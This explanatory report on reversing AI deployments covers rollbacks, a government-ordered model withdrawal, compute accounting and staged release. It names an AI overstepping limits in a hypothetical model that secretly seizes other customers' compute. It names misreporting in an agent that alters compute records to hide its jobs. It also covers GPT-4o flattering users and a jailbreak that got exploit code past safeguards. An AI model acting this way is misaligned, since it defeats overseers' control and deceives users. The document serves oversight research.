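When users complained in March and April 2026 that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had become worse, restoring an older checkpoint would not have helped, because the weights were not the cause. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, Anthropic lowered the tool's default amount of reasoning on 4 March to cut delays, and reversed this on 7 April. A change on 26 March to how the software reused earlier work contained a bug, which Anthropic fixed on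 10 April. On 16 April Anthropic instructed the models to be less wordy, which made their code worse, and it removed the instruction four days later.

The lab also needs a way to redirect users' requests and enough chips to answer them, including during the switch, when both versions have to run at once. A busy lab would soon find other work for chips kept idle for that purpose. Keeping the older model on sale is probably cheaper, because its servers would already be running and earning money.

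O'Brien and colleagues advise labs to write down in advance what will trigger a restriction and who may order it. If a model is about to give instructions for making a pathogen, software should block the answer without waiting for a person. For less clear cases, they point to Toyota's production line, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the work. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a model secretly takes over other customers' requests to get itself more computing power. The chief executive is asleep, so the head of the security team consults the playbook and shuts the model down without asking anyone.

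The drawback of making shutdown this easy is that false alarms interrupt customers and lead staff to ignore alerts. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest a low threshold for mild steps, such as filtering answers, and a high one for shutdown.

Recovery time includes detecting the fault, deciding what to do, switching users over, and confirming that the fault has gone and nothing else has broken. In the Claude Code case, detecting and deciding took most of that time. Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March but had trouble distinguishing them from normal feedback because each change affected different users at different times. Its tests and staff use did not reproduce the faults at first. The lower reasoning setting stayed in place for 34 days, although changing a default back should be quick.

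### The GPT-4o reversal

OpenAI's flattering update combined several changes, including better use of customer feedback, better memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but in OpenAI's early assessment, combining them caused the flattery.

After a model's initial training, OpenAI has it write answers, scores them, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. OpenAI believes the April changes, including the new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. The memory feature also made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

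OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the company's pre-release checks tested for it. The results of the checks it did run looked good. Some expert testers had doubts, though these were more about the model's tone and style than about flattery itself. OpenAI overrode them, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The stopgap change to the system prompt on Sunday night quickly removed much of the harm. The full rollback began on Monday 28 April and took a day because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. On Tuesday its chief executive, Sam Altman, said free users were back on the old version and paying subscribers would follow, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025).

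The users who got the update first, on Thursday 24 April, had the faulty model for about five days, and switching back took only one of those days. Faster switching would have helped less than taking the testers seriously, which would have prevented the whole episode. The prompt change also helped, because it gave most of the benefit of a rollback while the slower repair was under way. It worked because the fault was in the model's manner, but a lab could not rely on a sentence of instructions to stop a determined user from getting help with a weapon.

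Afterwards OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was somebody's judgement. It added tests for flattery, planned a trial phase for volunteers, and promised to announce small updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced this update because it expected the effect to be subtle. These changes should make rollbacks rarer, but none would speed up a rollback.

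### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against that use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to vetted organisations that defend computer systems.

Within two days, Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to get round some of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to senior officials on Thursday 11 June, according to media reports collected in Nolan's *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s* (2026). At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, Anthropic received a Commerce Department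 order barring all foreign nationals from both models. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

The company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to a person close to Anthropic cited in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*. If the 90 minutes began when the order arrived, they ended at 6:51 pm. Anthropic announced the suspension on its status page at 8:50 pm, though access may have ended earlier (IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) has a copy). Amazon's cloud service, which also sells Anthropic's models, announced at 9:26 pm that Anthropic had asked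 it to revoke access in all regions (IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) has the text).

All of Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Claude Opus 4.8, the latest of its less powerful models. Opus 4.8 already handled requests that Fable's safeguards blocked, so Anthropic had a substitute ready. Other companies' products did not always switch to it. GitLab's *Duo* (2026), an incident record from the programming-tools company, describes users getting error messages when they selected Fable. GitLab fixed this by removing Fable from the menu, after which users had to pick another model by hand. Vercel, which resells access to many models, told its customers that it did not know "if or when" Fable would return. When Fable did return, Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway* included instructions for naming a fallback model in advance.

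Customers in cybersecurity probably lost the most. Earlier that month, Anthropic had given more than 150 additional organisations access to Mythos, and companies were using it to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers could. Over 100 technology and security executives asked the government to lift the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). In Britain, the MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable.

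On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to what the company called a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, while Fable stayed off (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the group at over 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. On 1 July, after almost 19 days offline, Fable returned worldwide on Anthropic's own services, with the cloud platforms to follow.

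In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier stops Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding, so some customers got back a slightly less useful product.

### An unplanned drill

The June withdrawal exercised Anthropic's crisis capacity without a catastrophe, though nobody intended it as a drill. Comparing the withdrawal with the GPT-4o rollback makes it easier to see which parts of that capacity it exercised.

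| Stage | GPT-4o update, 2025 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | 2 to 3 days, by OpenAI | About 2 days, by Amazon |
| Deciding | Within a day, by OpenAI | About a day, by the US government |
| Switching | About 24 hours | Under 3.5 hours on Anthropic's own services |
| Confirming | Partly during the switch | Some outside products still showed errors on 13 June |

Anthropic's withdrawal went well. It turned off its best model worldwide in one evening, got a cloud partner to do the same, and kept selling everything else. Anthropic was faster than OpenAI, perhaps largely because withdrawal is simpler than rollback. OpenAI had to keep ChatGPT working with a different model.

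The drill is least informative about the decision to withdraw a model, because Anthropic didn't make that decision. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source familiar with the administration's thinking gave a similar account in Axios' *They screwed us*, while a source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to resolve the issue. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and a recall would probably have hurt the sale. It is still unknown whether a lab in that position would withdraw its best product on its own initiative.

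Anthropic may have had good reason to resist. Its tests found that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration of an exploit. These are a company's tests of its own product, but Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the Financial Times that the government should expect similar abilities from OpenAI's and Google's models. The government's better argument was that a jailbreak might release other abilities too. Nolan reports that an official told Axios that no other model on the market had reached Mythos's level. A bypass of Fable's safeguards could therefore, in principle, expose more than a bypass of GPT-5.5's. Anthropic replied that this bypass was narrow and that nobody had found one that unlocked Fable's abilities in general. On the published evidence,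 the withdrawal probably prevented little harm.

Both sides accept that governments sometimes need this power. O'Brien and colleagues mention a 2023 Senate hearing where Amodei and others discussed the need for ways to recall dangerous models. In June 2026 Anthropic still said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

One part of the drill tested whether Anthropic could withdraw access selectively. Anthropic failed that part, although the order made success very difficult. O'Brien and colleagues recommend keeping a list of approved customers who can retain access when everyone else loses it. Anthropic could already cut off a single customer, and had earlier revoked a global telecom company's access to Mythos. A list of approved companies would not have been enough in June, because those companies also employ foreigners.

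Whether Anthropic had enough spare capacity is less clear. Opus 4.8 produced more errors than usual a little over an hour after the suspension notice. Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #4692* (2026) reports that about 10% of requests to it failed for 80 minutes on 16 June, after a wider fault that had affected all the Sonnet and Opus models. Customers moving from Fable might have overloaded Opus 4.8, but Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) records a similar problem on 6 June, before Fable was on sale, so the extra load may not have been the cause.

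Anthropic also did not have to act during a known attack, or against a model that was trying to stay online. Since then it has promised to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a severity scale that rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. For the most severe class, Anthropic commits to begin "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it confirms the severity. This is close to the written trigger that O'Brien and colleagues asked for, but Anthropic does not promise to withdraw a model.

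### Where reversal fails

A lab can switch off only the copies of a model that it controls. If it has published the model's weights, or someone has stolen them, other people can keep running the model. O'Brien and colleagues therefore exclude openly released models from their framework. They also describe a hypothetical scenario in which people use one company's leaked model to develop attacks on a rival's safeguards, and the rival has to take its own model offline because it can't fix the weaknesses fast enough.

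Switching off a model also does not undo what it has already done. If Anthropic had deleted the model that filed 20 visa applications, the State Department would still have had them. Someone has to work out from the records what an agent did, tell the people affected and repair the damage case by case. If a pathogen design is already circulating, a lab can only prevent the next one. Fast detection therefore matters much more for agents that act in the world than for a chatbot that flatters people.

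A rollback can also return users to a model with the same fault. Opus 4.8, the obvious substitute for Fable, could also find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, so moving customers to it removed whatever further abilities Fable had but not the behaviour that had alarmed the government. The older GPT-4o was a better replacement, but OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* shows that the company was still working on flattery after the rollback. A lab should test the earlier version for the fault before sending everyone back to it. If the earlier version fails, the lab may have to withdraw both, which O'Brien and colleagues allow for. That would cost far more than an ordinary rollback, and everyday bad updates give a lab little practice at it.

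A model that a lab uses only internally has no paying customers to complain about it, so the lab loses the source of warning that OpenAI had in April 2025. The lab's own researchers would have to give up the model, and they may need it for their work. Redirecting customer traffic doesn't help if the danger comes from an agent running on the lab's own machines. Staff would have to stop the agent's jobs, cancel its passwords and perhaps quarantine the weights so that nobody could start another copy. *Deployment corrections* is mostly about models already released to customers, so it offers less guidance here.

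Even when reversal is technically easy, users may not accept it. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. Some users had become deeply attached to the older model, and one said it had helped them through anxiety and depression. After an outcry, Altman quickly promised to bring it back, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. OpenAI was only replacing an old product, and users might be more forgiving in a real emergency. But a sudden withdrawal would still be hardest on the people who depend on the model most.

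O'Brien and colleagues predicted that companies would become less willing to withdraw models as more people built on them. They noted that Microsoft had pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta had pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before many people could depend on either. Fable 5 had also been on sale for only three days. These cases are weak evidence that a lab could withdraw a model that hospitals or power companies had used for a year.

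Their remedy is to agree beforehand with such customers on a substitute, which could be an older model, ordinary software or a human operator. Contracts should let the lab restrict a model in an emergency without breaking its promises about reliability, since a lab that owes large refunds for downtime may put a dangerous model back too soon. Customers have an everyday reason to make these arrangements, because models often fail without any government order. IsDown listed elevated errors on at least one Claude model every day from 7 to 12 June.

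## Accounting for computing power

To stop a dangerous model that runs only inside a lab, staff have to know which jobs are using it and on which machines. Compute accounting gives them that information by recording which jobs ran on which chips, for whom and for how long, and how much computation each job used. ("Compute" is the industry's word for computing power.) Labs need much of the same information to send bills and decide how many chips to buy.

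*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on regulating AI through the companies that rent out chips, uses the term for estimating how much compute a customer has used on a given cluster, or group of connected machines. It distinguishes the amount of computation from the type of work. A cloud company may not know whether a customer is training a model or running one, but no single job can have used more compute than the customer's total.

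A lab can record much more about its own work. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each AI company keep a database with an entry for every job. An entry for a training run might look like this:

| Field | Invented entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Job | Run 114 | Which files and logs belong to it? |
| Owner | Language-model team | Who can explain it or stop it? |
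| Started by | An employee, not an AI agent | Did a person decide to run it? |
| Chips | 16,000 of one type, in cluster B | Which machines would staff switch off? |
| Hours | 1 March to 20 May | What was running on a given date? |
| Purpose | Training a new model | Should it continue during a slowdown? |
| Model and data | 400 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | How much computation should it need? |
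| Computation | 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations | Does it cross a legal threshold? |

Dean and Larsen also want each research job linked to any jobs and agents it started. An agent can launch a job that launches another agent, and without those links staff might stop only the first agent.

### Two ways to count a training run

Training a model takes a huge number of additions and multiplications, known as operations. Engineers can estimate the total from the size of the model and its training data:

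operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model weights, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. For each token, making a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations, which makes six. (Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and then only those count.)

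Engineers can also estimate the total from the hardware:

operations ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the speed at which chips do useful work, as a share of their peak speed. They lose the rest mostly by waiting for data or for each other.

The two estimates should roughly agree. In the invented entry, 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens give 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. If each of the 16,000 chips has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of it, together they perform 6.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, and the run should take about 65 days. But in the entry the run occupied the chips for 80 days, long enough for 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations, which leaves about 8 × 10²⁴ unexplained.

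To a finance team, this gap is 15 days on 16,000 chips, or nearly 5.8 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that is about $11.5 million. The run may have crashed and repeated work from an old checkpoint, in which case the lab should save checkpoints more often. The chips may have been waiting for a slow network. Or the 40% utilisation figure may be too high. The gap disappears if utilisation was 33%.

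The missing operations are enough to train a second model with 70 billion parameters on the same data, or to have the 400-billion-parameter model process about 10 trillion tokens, because running a model takes only about two operations per parameter per token. A security team would therefore look for checkpoints that nobody ordered and for unexpected network traffic.

If a crash explains 14 of the 15 days, the finance team will probably write off the last one. But the cluster could process almost 700 billion tokens with the full model in one day, so a security team should want to know whether it did.

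A cluster's total usage alone would not reveal a small unauthorised job. A single copy of a model might need only 16 chips, which is 0.1% of a 16,000-chip cluster and well within the error of any utilisation estimate. Finding that copy requires a record of each job and somebody to check the entries.

### Ordinary savings and emergency uses

A company that sells access to its models has to measure usage to charge for it, and has to know which chips are idle. Dean and Larsen count spare machines, downtime and new equipment not yet in service as idle, and put the idle share at 7% in a made-up example. Labs publish little about their real waste, but a hypothetical lab that pays $2 an hour for each of 100,000 chips spends about $1.75 billion a year, so recovering even 1% would save $17.5 million. That would pay for a good-sized accounting team, so basic compute accounting easily passes the funding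 test.

Records also show the full cost of a project. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a widely quoted budget of $6 million. According to the paper, V3 learned partly from the outputs of a more powerful model, DeepSeek-R1, and the $6 million leaves out the compute used to train R1. A manager who planned the next project from that figure would budget far too little.

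According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, labs also spend a lot of compute on experiments to find out which training methods work. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explained that a lab wants to be sure of its methods before it pays for a large run. Knowing how much compute each experiment used helps a lab decide which to repeat at a larger scale.

In an emergency, the same database could help staff find jobs that nobody authorised. If a lab learned that one of its models was sabotaging code, staff could also look up every job using that model and stop only those. Without the database, they might have to stop everything, including the monitoring systems and the services that customers depend on.

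Governments may need such lists too. In November 2026, California published recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and require companies to have verified plans for carrying one out, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). A company can't fully comply with a shutdown order if it doesn't know where every copy of the model is running.

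Compute records could also help a lab prove that it has paused a training run. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports Altman saying that the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. To check such a statement, an outsider would need an entry showing that the job had stopped. Because the lab could have moved the work to another cluster, the outsider would also need a complete list of the lab's chips and an account of what each was doing during the pause.

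Most labs probably already keep the basic records for billing and planning. Arguments for compute accounting therefore make a difference mainly when they lead labs to add something the finance team doesn't need, such as links between agents and the jobs they start, or an inventory that outsiders can check.

### Legal thresholds

Lawmakers use training compute to decide which models deserve extra scrutiny because it is related to a model's abilities and a developer can estimate it before training begins. A high threshold also spares small developers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The invented run would pass the EU threshold on its 19th day and California's after about 181 days on the same chips.

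These numbers are hard to apply without rules about what to count. According to the text in AGORA, SB 53 counts the computing power used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training on scored answers) or other material modification. The definition doesn't mention failed runs, experiments or other models that helped with the training.

Casper and colleagues knew of only two published guides to counting computing power: a 2024 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, and the European Commission's 2025 draft guidance. Both allow reasonable estimates, but they differ on distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, called the teacher. Only the Commission's draft counts the computing power used to train the teacher.

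Suppose a developer spends 2 × 10²⁵ operations on a teacher model and 8 × 10²⁴ on a smaller model that learns from it. The Forum's method puts the smaller model under the EU threshold, but the Commission's method puts its total at 2.8 × 10²⁵, nearly three times the threshold. Casper and colleagues agree with the Commission, because otherwise a developer could shift most of the computation to a teacher model, where it wouldn't count toward the smaller model's total.

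They also want developers to count abandoned branches and repeated computation. The cause of the 15-day gap would then matter legally. If the chips spent those days repeating lost work, the invented run used 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations, but if they were waiting for data, it used only 3.6 × 10²⁵.

Casper and colleagues would leave two kinds of compute out of the count. The first is compute used to make free, openly available models and data, because a developer usually can't find out how much was used. They suggest that regulators might still count anything the same developer released in roughly the previous six months, to stop a company from resetting its count by releasing a half-finished model. The second is compute used only to reduce risks to society, such as testing whether a model could help build a weapon. If this compute counted, a lab near a threshold would have a reason to test less.

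The safety exemption is reasonable, but it gives labs a reason to describe ordinary research as safety work. Casper and colleagues would therefore require an itemised report that an auditor could check, with a justification for each exemption and estimate. Exempt jobs should also stay in the lab's internal database, since someone could label an unauthorised job as safety work.

They also propose separate thresholds for money and compute. Data written by people is expensive but uses no compute, while data generated by models is cheap but uses a lot. A developer could therefore stay under either threshold by choosing one kind of data over the other. Finally, they suggest updates every three or six months. The California Department of Technology has to review the state's definitions only once a year, starting by 1 January 2027.

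### Frontier models below the threshold

California's first review comes just after evidence that its threshold may be too high. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That figure covers reinforcement learning as well as initial training, according to a clarification cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong discussion. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) attributes most of the recent growth in abilities to better algorithms, though he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

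So most of these Claude models appear to fall outside California's definition of a frontier model. SB 53 still covers Anthropic if it has trained, or started to train, even one model above the computing threshold. But the law only encourages companies to report critical safety incidents involving models below the threshold. Kaplan's statement does not rule out that Anthropic's most powerful models are above it. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks Mythos 5, Fable 5 and probably Opus 5.5 used more computing power than the threshold.

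Lowering the threshold would cover more models, but better algorithms would make the new threshold outdated too. Reinforcement learning also changes how capable a model can become with a given amount of compute. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) summarises Kaplan's figures for three older models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after their initial training, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities.

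These figures are part of Kaplan's reply to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki had proposed that labs set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. A lab would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan warns that limiting only pretraining could push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which may bring its own safety risks. Anthropic would rather combine tests of the finished model's abilities, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and measurements of how much AI contributes to building its successors.

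Tests of a model's abilities are closer to what regulators care about, but a developer can't run them until the model exists. SB 53 calls for the state to prefer definitions developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify, and compute does better on both counts. A sensible compromise would be to use a lower compute threshold to decide which models need testing, and the test results to decide which need strict controls.

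Participants in the LessWrong discussion worried more about international agreements. Some plans for slowing AI assume that inspectors can watch every cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. If such a model needs less compute than the planners expected, a secret project can be smaller and a pause can't safely last as long. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require. As an outsider, he guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods could match it with about 10²⁶. The hypothetical cluster of 16,000 chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in only six months.

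### Split jobs, reinforcement learning and altered records

A developer can divide its work among several suppliers. If it split the hypothetical run evenly among four cloud companies, each would see a job of 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU threshold. The developer's own database would still show the total, provided it included rented chips. Casper and colleagues treat formal partners as a single developer so that companies can't avoid a threshold by dividing a project between them.

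Records at frontier labs would also miss much of the world's computing power. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading labs together probably used less than half. A lab's database therefore can't show whether somebody is running stolen weights elsewhere, so the cloud company hosting them would have to detect it.

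Reinforcement learning makes the simple formula unreliable. The model generates many attempts at each task, and the lab may train on only some of them. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model generates 20 trillion tokens and is trained on 5 trillion of them. Generation takes about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations and training takes 1.2 × 10²⁵. Applying the formula to only the 5 trillion training tokens would miss more than half of the total. The hardware estimate covers both stages, but chips usually have lower utilisation during generation, so the lab has to measure utilisation separately for each stage.

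Running a finished model, known as inference, does not normally count towards the thresholds. But a lab can train on text that a model wrote for a customer, so a job sold to a customer can also produce training data. Dean and Larsen's database would record whether each inference job's output is used for training.

An AI agent with enough access could also alter the records. It might delete its own job, charge it to another team or mark its chips as idle. Unlike most logs, though, compute records are ones that staff can check against physical evidence. The chip-hours recorded for jobs and idle time should add up to the number of chips multiplied by the hours elapsed. A busy chip draws much more power than an idle one, so a separate electricity meter can expose work on chips that the database lists as idle.

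This check works only if the agent can't alter the meter readings as well, and it is weak against false labels. A meter may show that a group of chips is busy, but not whether an agent is using them for the experiment its owner approved. Someone has to read the code or the agent's transcript to find that out.

### Records for a slowdown

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). It had 1,134 signatories at publication, including Amodei (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and more than 1,200 by the next day. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to such work (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz,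 *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

Several later proposals depend on compute records. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a breakdown of how the company divides its compute. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor such figures, with access comparable to its own risk assessors'. California's recommendations would let the state cap the use of AI to design its own successors, and officials would need a way to measure that use.

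Dean and Larsen, who have worked out the accounting in more detail, propose that labs slow down by moving chips to other work instead of switching them off. In their illustration, research that makes models more capable falls from 66% of a lab's compute to 20%, while serving customers rises to 51%. The lab would keep earning money from those chips, so slowing down would cost it less.

Each lab would measure the computing power of its different chips in a common unit, classify every job and publish each category's share of the total, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the result. The lab would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classified as not improving capabilities. Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that SB 53 requires, and later in financial reports or another channel with real penalties for false statements.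 They think chief executives would then check the figures carefully, if only to avoid misreporting them by accident.

Classifying the jobs is difficult because much safety research also makes models more useful. Dean and Larsen count any job with a positive effect on capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. This rule closes a loophole, but a lab that had to cut capabilities research might cut valuable safety work too.

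Dean and Larsen acknowledge that the basic version could not reliably verify a slowdown, because labs would have strong reasons to cheat. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6% with extra measures, but that may still be too much. For a hypothetical lab with 500,000 chips like those in the invented run, 6% is 30,000 chips, which could perform 10²⁶ operations in just over three months. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 needed less than that. So this kind of audit could show that a lab had moved most of its compute to other work, but it couldn't rule out one secret training run.

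More accurate checks would need better technology. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, discuss some options in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a guest post on the blog Noahpinion. These include chips that securely report what code they are running, spot checks on computations, and power meters that help show what kind of work a data centre is doing. Such tools could let rival companies or countries check each other without seeing trade secrets. None is mature, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people worldwide work on them. Fist and Khan want government and industry to lead a consortium to develop them.

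They are not certain that slowing AI would do more good than harm. They therefore propose five criteria for any preparation:

- It targets only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
- It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely.
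- It does not systematically put more cautious labs and countries at a disadvantage.
- It does not create a regulator that others are likely to misuse.

The third criterion resembles the funding test but is easier to pass. A cheap measure can meet it without any ordinary benefit, and any benefits need not go to the lab. Internal compute records pass both tests. Technology for checking a rival country's data centres would save a lab little in a normal year, so it probably fails the funding test, but it could meet the third criterion if it were cheap enough.

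Publishing the records fits the fourth and fifth criteria less well. If a cautious lab were the only one to publish its figures, it would show competitors how it divides its chips and get nothing similar in return, so a common requirement would be fairer. A government that held every lab's full database would have a detailed guide to the labs' research, which officials could leak or use to favour one company. Dean and Larsen's plan reduces that danger by giving the details to an auditor and publishing mostly totals.

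## Giving access in stages

Staged access limits how many people can use a model before anyone has found its dangers, whereas compute records help a lab find a dangerous model that is already running. The lab opens the model to successively larger or less vetted groups, and between steps it decides whether to go on, wait or go back.

Staged access takes two forms. In a random stage, the lab gives the new model to a small, roughly random share of all its users. In a vetted stage, it starts with people or organisations it trusts.

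| | Random stage | Vetted stage |
|---|---|---|
| First users | Perhaps 1% of everybody | Trusted groups, such as security firms |
| Main purpose | Catch faults while they affect few people | Keep the model from attackers and give defenders time |
| Evidence before the next step | Crashes, errors, speed, complaints | What the users found, signs of misuse, strength of the safeguards |
| Who usually decides | Engineers, or software that applies their limits | The lab's leaders, sometimes with a government |

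Random and vetted groups can't easily replace each other. A random group resembles the whole user base, so its experience is a good guide to everyone's, but it may include an attacker. A vetted group should contain very few attackers, but its experience is a worse guide, since a bank's security team uses a model very differently from a student writing an essay.

OpenAI tried another kind of staging in 2019 with GPT-2, an early text generator. It worried that people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading text, so it published four versions of increasing size between February and November. Anyone could download each version, so the stages limited the model's ability rather than its number of users, and OpenAI couldn't have taken a version back. It released the full model after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. InfoQ (2026) reported that when Anthropic held back a model in April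 2026, Reddit users brought up GPT-2 while debating whether the new warnings were hype.

### The CrowdStrike update

Ordinary software shows most clearly why random stages pay for themselves. The security company CrowdStrike sells a program called Falcon, part of which runs so deep inside Windows that a fault there can crash the whole machine. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent its customers a small file of new rules for spotting attacks, and their computers began to crash.

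CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a mismatch between the rules, which could refer to 21 pieces of information, and Falcon, which supplied only 20. When a rule referred to the 21st, Falcon read past the end of its list and crashed Windows. The mismatch had existed since February, but CrowdStrike's tests had missed it because every test rule accepted any value in the 21st position, so Falcon never tried to read it. Several earlier files had worked for the same reason.

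The faulty file was live for 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million Windows devices. That was under 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to large organisations whose services other people rely on. Withdrawing the file didn't fix the machines that had already crashed, and it took until 29 July for about 99% of Falcon installations on Windows to be back online.

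A random first stage would have caught this fault. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of those machines and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed and 8.4 million would have kept working. A first stage of 1,000 machines would probably have been enough to reveal the fault.

CrowdStrike concluded that it should release every such file in stages. A new file now has to pass a test on a small "canary" group before CrowdStrike sends it to successively wider groups. After each step, the company waits and collects data on how the machines are doing. If it sees crashes, slowdowns or a jump in false alarms, it can roll the file back. Customers also got more control over when and where they receive these updates.

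CrowdStrike designed these files to respond quickly to new attacks, so releasing them in stages means customers in the last group wait longest for protection. Similarly, when a lab releases a model in stages, some users wait longer for a better model or for a fix to a bad one.

For most updates, the benefits of staged access outweigh the drawbacks. If OpenAI had recognised the flattery in GPT-4o while only 1% of users had the update, the other 99% would never have encountered it. A first stage also helps a lab avoid overwhelming its servers. If 1% of users keep 300 chips busy, serving everybody will take roughly 30,000, and the lab can find that out before the service fails. And early complaints arrive while the designers can still change the product cheaply. Random stages therefore easily pass the funding test.

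### What a small first group can reveal

How well random stages do on the crisis test depends on how rare the dangerous fault is. Suppose a fault occurs in a fraction r of sessions, and the first stage consists of n sessions. Then

expected cases = n × r

chance of at least one case = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

The second line works by finding the chance that every session escapes the fault and subtracting it from 1. It assumes that the fault is equally likely in each session. For a first stage of one million sessions, the results are:

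| Fault occurs once in | Expected cases | Chance of at least one | Sessions needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 sessions | 100 | Almost 100% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 99.995% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 3 million |
| 10 million | 0.1 | 10% | 30 million |
| 100 million | 0.01 | 1% | 300 million |

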